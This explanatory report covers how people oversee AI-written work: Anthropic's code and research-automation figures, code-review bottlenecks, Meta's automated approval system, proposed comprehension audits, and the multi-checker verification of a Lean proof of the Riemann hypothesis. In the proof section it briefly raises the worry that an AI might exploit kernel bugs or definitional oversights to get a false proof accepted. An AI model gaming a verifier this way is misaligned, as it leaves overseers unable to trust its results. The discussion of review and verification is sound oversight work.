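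A harder problem is that each rubric records the standards of a particular project's maintainers, and METR's 68% suggests that others would sometimes decide differently. Outsiders can't easily find out how often. When Cognition launched FrontierCode, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them. Keeping the tasks private also prevents the kind of public audit that exposed the faults in Humanity's Last Exam. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, the research group Epoch AI lists the previous version under the label "Not enough info".

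## Engineers and researchers who direct and review AI's work at Anthropic and elsewhere

Like the maintainers behind FrontierCode, engineers at AI companies have to decide whether to accept changes that a model wrote. They do this many times a day, sometimes for the software that will train the next model. In June 2026 Anthropic published detailed figures on this work in *When AI builds itself*, along with several tests of how much of Anthropic's research a model can take over.

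### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores the quality. If a model writes 400 lines where a careful engineer would have written 100, the count quadruples but the company is no better off. Claude also does jobs that people had put off for years. In April it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors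 to a thousandth of its earlier rate. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so it probably wouldn't have been done without Claude.

Employees' own estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Experiments could give a better answer, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to measure the speed-up among outside developers and decided that its newer data were unreliable. More and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they are probably the ones it helps most.

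Anthropic's staff don't all agree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. This is useful, because skilled engineers had written the code and missed those bugs. But the reviewer missed the other two-thirds, and Anthropic gave no figure for false alarms, which somebody has to read and dismiss.

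### Choosing the next experiment

Research at an AI company includes a lot of work towards goals someone has already set, and models are now very good at this. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

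Deciding what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. Various models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude with access to the session's outcome then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

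Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 cases, each figure could be off by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

The way Anthropic chose these moments limits what the result can tell us. In each one, the company already knew that the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and Opus 4.5 still failed to beat it almost half the time. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. Suppose a researcher makes one weak move for every nine strong ones. A team that always did what Mythos Preview suggested would improve on the researcher's choice in about

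0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24.4%

of its decisions. It would do better to ask the model only when the researcher is about to go wrong, but researchers on a detour don't usually know it yet.

### A safety project run by agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

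Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%. With a hypothetical floor of 60 and ceiling of 80, the researchers would have scored 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They came up with hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared their findings with each other.

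People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. This was a large contribution, because a clear score let the agents try one idea after another and see which worked. Two people working for a week also put in far fewer hours than the agents did. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the agents may have partly found methods that suited the small test setup.

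### The figures for August 2026

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, and that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definitions, which come from an Epoch AI scale. A model leads when it completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person doesn't have to understand how the model did the work.

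OpenAI has published similar measures, including its researchers' productivity, their use of coding agents, and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues put the share of new code that AI writes at 75% or more at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that Google's chief executive gave a figure of 75% in 2026, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and said that engineers approve all the AI-written code. The companies may count AI-written code differently, so small differences between these shares mean little.

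None of the published measures covers whether staff understand what the models produce. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that people there are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models. He says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as roon said that staff now have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has written, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

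### Will people keep choosing what to research?

Anthropic employees mostly say that people have the ideas, and models implement and test them much faster than before. The company gives arguments for and against this division of labour lasting.

More data and computing power might not give models the judgement of a great researcher. In that case, models would stay at roughly the level of a competent researcher until somebody had a new idea about how to build them. Anthropic includes this possibility for completeness but doesn't consider it likely, mainly because every ability it can measure has improved along a similar curve. Models also used to be bad at explaining why a joke is funny and then got good at it, so their research judgement could improve too.

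Anthropic also argues that whether models can have great ideas matters less than it seems to. Major ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most of the progress in between comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models could do nearly all of that without a great idea. People would still set the direction, but each person would direct far more work. The company already has many more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

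The rise from 51% to 64% counts against the view that judgement is beyond models, although it comes from only one test and the models did poorly against strong human moves. In all three of Anthropic's tests, a person had already chosen the problem, so the tests don't measure how well a model would choose one. People who expect judgement to stay human are usually thinking of the ability to choose problems.

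### Why review becomes the limit

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 70% of that time, or 28 hours, writing code. The other 12 hours go on reviewing colleagues' changes, meetings and planning. AI then makes the writing eight times faster. The same week's work now takes

28 ÷ 8 + 12 = 15.5 hours

so the engineer is 40 ÷ 15.5, or about 2.6, times faster overall. Even if the code took no time at all to write, the remaining 12 hours would limit the gain to 40 ÷ 12, or about 3.3 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole.

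The example is optimistic, because it assumes the other 12 hours stay the same. Engineers who finish early usually write more code, which their colleagues then have to review. Someone who spent an hour a day reviewing in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much code at the same pace. The alternatives are to read faster, skip some of the code or hand some to a machine. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck there.

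### What happened at 655 firms

Anthropic is an unusual company, with early access to its own best models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies ordinary firms, using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security and legal approval took longer at some of them. Chen and Stratton compare how each firm changed after adoption with how firms that hadn't yet adopted changed over the same months. If output rose by 50% at the adopters and by 10% at the others, they would credit the tools with about 40 percentage points. They assume that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tools.

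Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the November results for AI agents:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Time from submitting a change to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
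| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

A task counts as finished when the work is in use, which means much of the extra code had not turned into extra software. The August version of the paper, with data only up to March, found no significant rise in finished tasks. The agents may have become more useful in between, but the two versions also cover different sets of firms.

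*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that successive AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

The day before reading the November version, Woodruff had argued in an essay that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without really reading it. The results changed Woodruff's mind. Reviewers at these firms spent longer on each change and wrote more comments, and bugs did not increase. Woodruff now thinks the delay largely reflects reviewers catching bad code and sending it back.

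Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineers may be better run than most, though, and a count of bug reports doesn't show how serious the bugs were. *Vibe Coding* reports worse results from another analytics company, Faros, which followed 22,000 developers and found that bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than output. Chen and Stratton's comparison with firms that hadn't yet adopted AI makes their finding on bugs fairly convincing, but they have no data on incidents, so Faros could still be right about those.

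Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve the problem quickly. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the part of the code under review, and a new employee takes time to learn it. AI reviewers haven't solved the problem either. About four in five of the firms had adopted one, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the years to 2031. Firms' software output rises by 57.8% if review stays as slow as it is now, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A five-year simulation is a weak forecast for a technology that changes this quickly, but the size of the gap gives managers a strong reason to want faster approvals. Woodruff worries that they will get them by having one model approve another's work, since approval times don't measure whether anybody understood the code.

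A manager's productivity target can push a firm toward replacing human code review with AI review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer told its several hundred engineers in June 2025 to double productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. At what appears to be the same company, the amount of code to review doubled, and AI reviews largely replaced human ones.

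### What reviewers say about the work

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had especially heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 of the developers' colleagues in July and August 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft.

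Of the surveyed developers who could compare reviewing before and after their colleagues began writing code with AI, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder, 22% said it had become easier, and the rest reported no change.

| Problem | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify something | 49% | 26% |
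| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

AI seems to have improved change descriptions, which models write readily, but authors have become worse at answering questions about their own work. One developer recalled asking an author about a choice and hearing that the AI had just done it that way. Another used to review changes from reliable colleagues less strictly, but can no longer tell how much of the work is theirs, so every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

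The table and Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews became longer and drew more comments can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If worse code arrives, a reviewer can spend more time on it than before and still not review it as thoroughly as they would like. Some reviewers also feel pushed to hurry. One interviewee said of colleagues who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

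Most developers in the survey had used AI to help them review code. Of those asked, 78% said it had made their reviews better and 4% said worse. But developers who used AI had slightly more trouble keeping up with reviews than those who didn't, most likely because developers with too much to review are the ones who turn to it. The survey can't establish this, since it only compares people at one point in time.

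Reviewers found it most helpful to get more support from the organisation and to have authors do more of the checking themselves, for example by going through an AI review before submitting. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with the most complaints may have been keener to answer. The company also gives its developers unusually free access to AI, so reviewers elsewhere may have fewer of these problems for now.

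### Changes that software approves at Meta

Meta has gone further and lets software approve some changes. It did so because developers were producing more code while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Within a year, the average change that a person submitted and merged roughly doubled in length, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. Together these come to about three times as much code per developer.

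Meta's system is called RADAR. For most AI-written changes it works in three steps, and a change has to pass all of them:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as systems that fall under US financial reporting law, and tools without a good record. One group of AI tools needs 60 days without causing an incident.
2. A statistical model predicts how likely the change is to cause trouble. Depending on the tool's record, the safest 20% or 50% of changes typically go through. For code that people wrote, the usual limit is the safest 5%.
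3. A language model reads the change. It approves only if everything in it belongs to a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

Everything else goes to a person. Approved AI changes also take effect only after a delay, during which a reviewer can still reject them.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers had to undo the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents (failures in software that people are using) was one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes.

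These figures don't show that software reviews code fifty times better than people, or even as well, because RADAR gets the changes that were least likely to go wrong. Adams and colleagues give an example of how the risk model can work, in which the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of incidents. The other 90% then account for 40%. Per change, the incident rates of the two groups compare as

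(60 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 13.5

So if a company sorted its changes this way and reviewed none of them, the safer group would still cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the other group's rate. For a fair comparison, Meta would have to assign similar low-risk changes at random to human reviewers or to RADAR, which it has not done.

The results do show that a large company can find hundreds of thousands of changes that rarely cause trouble and take them off its reviewers' hands. The typical time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. (The paper also reports a cut of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which can't be right, since a cut of 100% would already bring it to zero.)

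### Does anyone need to read every line?

Some companies have decided that nobody should review the code their AI agents write, and the software firm StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has set out steps of AI adoption and thinks Anthropic is close to the fourth, at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and people mostly look at exceptions. But guidelines from the security group OWASP and from Debian, which makes a free operating system, require a person to review every change.

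The best argument for giving up line-by-line code reading is that people were never very good at it. Engineers missed the bugs behind Anthropic's incidents, and a tired reviewer with forty changes waiting will miss more. A program can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification, so nobody has to read the code to check that it does. A person also seems to add little by reading the thousandth deletion of unused code.

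The opposing argument is partly that only someone with wider knowledge would notice some errors. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI fix that solved one problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their email. The team found out only after merging it. A second model may not catch such an error if it has learned the same habits as the first, just as extra labellers don't help when they all mistake the Siamese cat for a Burmese.

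Reading AI's work also teaches reviewers how the system works. One interviewee had built an AI reviewer but was reluctant to let it run unattended, because reviewing was their main way of following what was happening in the product. A team that stops reading has to get this knowledge another way or lose it, and people's skills may also fade.

Much of the disagreement goes away once people say which code they mean. Meta's figures are good evidence for letting software approve routine changes, but not for letting it approve a new method of training a model, where no list of safe categories exists and a mistake may only show up months later. Somebody has to understand that kind of work, and a recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone did.

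### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly with what they call **comprehension audits**. Independent auditors would spend months inside an AI company and choose pieces of work to examine, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They would first study the code and records without telling the team. Then, at short notice, they would call the people responsible to a meeting that might last an hour and a half.

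The meeting is like the oral examination for a doctorate. Staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. The knowledge can be spread across a team, as long as at least one person can answer for each important aspect. Staff have to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the decisions made along the way, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry can yet do so.

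The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the shortfall. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases.

Auditors couldn't examine everything, but a sample would reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of the company's projects would fail and the auditors choose *n* at random, then

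chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance would drop to 58%, and auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%.

Bodkin and colleagues found evidence that reviewers are paying less attention. They counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The share of changes without such signs that got any human review stayed at about 80%. The share was much lower for 42 accounts that submit huge numbers of changes automatically.

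Reviewers may be doing as much work as before, despite the fall in comments. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would drop to about 35% of its earlier level, which is close to what happened. Each line gets less attention either way. But people can understand code without commenting on it, and open-source projects may differ from work inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

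One objection is that staff will cram. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the short notice makes this difficult, and that auditors should look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work. Auditors would still find it hard to tell real understanding from a good evening's preparation with an AI tutor. But even staff who crammed would learn more about their own work.

Auditors' independence is a bigger problem. Few people know enough to question a leading laboratory's researchers about their work, and those who do would depend on the laboratory for access and perhaps for income. Bodkin and colleagues would like a regulator or other outside body to choose the auditors. They also expect competing companies to press for weaker audits, and suggest only a rule binding all of them would fully prevent this.

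Others would say that human understanding is the wrong thing to protect. Some researchers want to automate AI research entirely, and if models became better reviewers than people, an audit would delay good work because nobody could explain it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that even the supporters of full automation admit they don't yet know how to make it safe. An audit can only show whether somebody was in a position to notice a mistake, not whether the work is right, since people can understand a design thoroughly and still be wrong about it.

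Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to have its staff tested. Nobody has yet carried out a comprehension audit at a leading laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a trial at one such laboratory, in which a failed audit would not stop a release.

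## How people checked a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines of code in a language called Lean, with no paper to explain it. Reading it at ten seconds a line, 40 hours a week, would take almost 23 years. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. Yet the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the language and its library, announced their "full confidence" in the proof.

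They had not read the proof either. Programs had checked its steps, while people examined whether the programs were reliable and were checking the right thing.

### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

A **formal proof** includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a program can check it, whereas an ordinary proof leaves out steps that an expert reader can supply. Several systems can check formal proofs, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians. Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had produced in 11 days.

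**Mathlib** is Lean's shared library, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Anyone who needs a standard result can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

The **kernel** is the small part of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid. Other parts help people write proofs, and mistakes in those parts do no harm as long as the kernel checks the result. For example, if a proof has established that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, and concludes that *a* = *c*, the kernel checks that a rule allows this conclusion. The check doesn't depend on what *a*, *b* and *c* are for, so the kernel can check mathematics that nobody understands.

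Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog, listing four questions to answer before relying on AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions to certify the proof.

### Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?

The kernel checks a proof of whatever statement the code contains, even if that statement is the wrong one. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

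The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every complex number except 1. Complex numbers have a real part and an imaginary part. The places where ζ is zero control how the primes are distributed, and Riemann conjectured that, apart from some known exceptions, they all have real part ½. Mathlib already contained a formal version, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*:

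| Clause in Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(*s*) is zero, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or any later number in that series, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½. |

The third clause excludes the known exceptions, such as *s* = −2. Without it, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

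A mistake like that would probably have come to light, because a false statement has no valid proof. Exempting too much is more dangerous. If the third clause had ℂ (the complex numbers) in place of ℕ (the natural numbers), it would exempt every *s*, because *n* = −*s*/2 − 1 would always be a valid choice. The statement would be trivially true, and a proof a few lines long would pass every checker, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open. Only a reader who knows what the statement should be can catch this error.

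Loeffler's first version left out the fourth clause. Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but Lean works more smoothly if every function has a value everywhere, so it fills such gaps with arbitrary values, such as 0 for 1/0. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if ζ(1) were 0 in Mathlib, the statement would be false. After a delicate calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that Mathlib's value is ½(γ − log 4π), where γ ≈ 0.577. This is about −0.98, so the omission was harmless. They warned that an AI searching for proofs might exploit this kind of oversight.

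Readers also have to trust that `riemannZeta` correctly defines the Riemann zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll proved in Lean that it has several of the zeta function's classical properties, including Euler's formula ζ(2) = π²/6, which a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy.

Experts had therefore vetted this statement long before anyone had proved it. The release also contains four other theorems, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ that help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that the release supplies its own statements about these functions. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes real zeros that would otherwise make the statement false. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has published an explanation of why the release's statements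 are correct. However, these statements have not had the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's has had.

Other theorems take far longer to state. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he considered Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence that the statement is true, but weaker evidence that it is as strong as the intended theorem. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

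### Does the code compile?

Compiling means running Lean over every file to see whether it reports errors. This takes little judgement, but it needs a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores. Buzzard had also isolated the code from the rest of the machine, because code written by an AI could in theory delete files.

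Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the Riemann proof on the day it was released. All 175,187 files compiled without an error, as Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of other people had reported the same result by the next day.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so one copy of Claude was helping to check what another had written. This matters less than it would in a code review, because nobody has to rely on Claude's account of the results. Sutherland published the logs, the exported proof and instructions for repeating the main checks.

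A Lean proof can appear to compile without errors and still be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a bug in how it cuts up pieces of text. The kernel was not at fault, but the bug was in every stable version up to and including 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof.

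### Does it prove that statement?

Somebody could hide a new definition of ζ in the 17 million lines, making it equal 1 everywhere. The Riemann hypothesis would then hold automatically because the function would have no zeros, and the last line of the code would still look correct. Somebody could also add the hypothesis as an **axiom**, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof.

To rule out the first trick, members of the Lean community wrote a short file that uses only Mathlib and states the theorem, with a blank where the proof should be. Two separate programs then compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library. When Sutherland last updated the results that evening, one program had confirmed that they matched and the other was still running. The second had also confirmed the match by the next day.

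Sutherland also had Lean list every axiom behind the five theorems and found only the three standard ones. The copy of the Mathlib library was identical to the official one, byte for byte.

### Is the proof valid?

Every check so far could be worthless if the kernel accepts bad proofs. The communities therefore exported the complete proof as plain data, which can't run any hidden code, and gave it to other checkers as well as to Lean's own kernel. The unpacked file is 61.6 gigabytes. Sutherland's results from the first day include checks of the export and of the compiled files:

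| Checker | Where it comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run by itself | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files |
| nanoda | Written independently by Chris Bailey | Accepted the export after 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written by Mario Carneiro, closely following the official kernel | Accepted all the compiled files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
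| con-leche | Written by Claude under Joachim Breitner's supervision | Accepted the export after just over three minutes |

The version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition in it. This didn't mean the proof had an error, and a newer version worked.

### The bugs of 2026

People had good reason to run several checkers. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help, and the kernel accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

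de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. The kernel didn't check part of a certain kind of nested definition, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", which is the worst thing a kernel can accept, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

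A week-old version of nanoda had also accepted the disproof. It checked the spot that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof used both that bug and the kernel's. lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Extra checkers, like the people who labelled cats for ImageNet, help only if they make different mistakes.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that second checkers were worth the trouble, comparing them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when the first one does. Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Evidence against this view emerged two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. These mistakes came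 from a deliberate search, not from a faulty proof that someone had believed, but the result shows that an up-to-date second checker can block real errors.

Some people also worried that an AI under pressure to prove something might look for a kernel bug to exploit. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI do this without being asked. But models had become very good at finding such bugs, and Breitner (2026) concluded in *Riemann con leche* that the real remedy was a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

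Breitner's first attempt, begun with Claude on 30 July, justified each step of each proof separately in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. The later checker, con-leche, instead relies on a single proof that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has an interpretation in set theory. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes Breitner's supervision as heavy.

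People still have to trust a few things. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let through a false one. The compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a program the computer can run, could also introduce a mistake. To reduce this last risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The communities also used this translation, called con-ron, to check the Riemann proof. A false proof would get past all the checkers only if several programs in different languages failed on the same 61.6 gigabytes, which is very unlikely.

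### Who found the proof

Anthropic had already asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a smaller result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work.

The full proof took about six weeks, according to a timeline that begins on 6 October. Alpöge had planned since his student days to attack the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He says he noticed that two ideas worked well together in a much simpler setting, and steered Claude towards a setting where they might work for the real problem. After that, Claude increasingly took the lead. Alpöge says Claude astonished him tens of times. In one case, Claude suggested controlling a sum over primes up to *X* by chaining together about √*X* copies of a construction called a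 theta lift, or about a thousand copies when *X* is a million.

Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in this later part. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge paraphrased Claude's summary of the steps he doesn't know well. His account is the main evidence of who did what, and he works for the company that sells Claude, but he credits Claude with steps he could have claimed. He contributed mostly judgement, choosing the problem and recognising which analogy was worth pursuing. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

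Alpöge also tried having Claude write the proof out in ordinary language, which produced more than 250,000 pages. The first theorem began by observing that a number different from ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. He decided it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable and released only the Lean code.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said after the release (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026). The checkers had established that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. A mathematician who understands a proof also knows which steps contain the idea, why it works here, and where else it might work. Lean checks none of this. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will also certify that 17 + 18 = 35, which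 is correct but not interesting.

The outline of the argument was clear within days. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three parts. The first and hardest proves that certain weighted sums over primes can't grow much faster than √*X*. The second shows that a zero with real part above ½ would make those sums grow faster than this, so there is no such zero. The third uses a symmetry of ζ, by which an unexpected zero with real part 0.3 would imply another with real part 0.7, which the second part has ruled out. So every remaining zero has real part exactly ½. The second and third parts are well understood.

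In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. He put a readable proof about fluid flow first, a second fluids proof that was technically readable but needed proper writing up next, and the Riemann proof last. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao had argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for explaining, refereeing and simplifying proofs. He thinks the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

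Work on shortening and explaining the proof began at once, much of it with AI. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, posted two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of 76,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted the 76,000-line version. Rubinstein also published a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with three AI systems. The guide's second version reduces the hardest part of the proof to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for that part.

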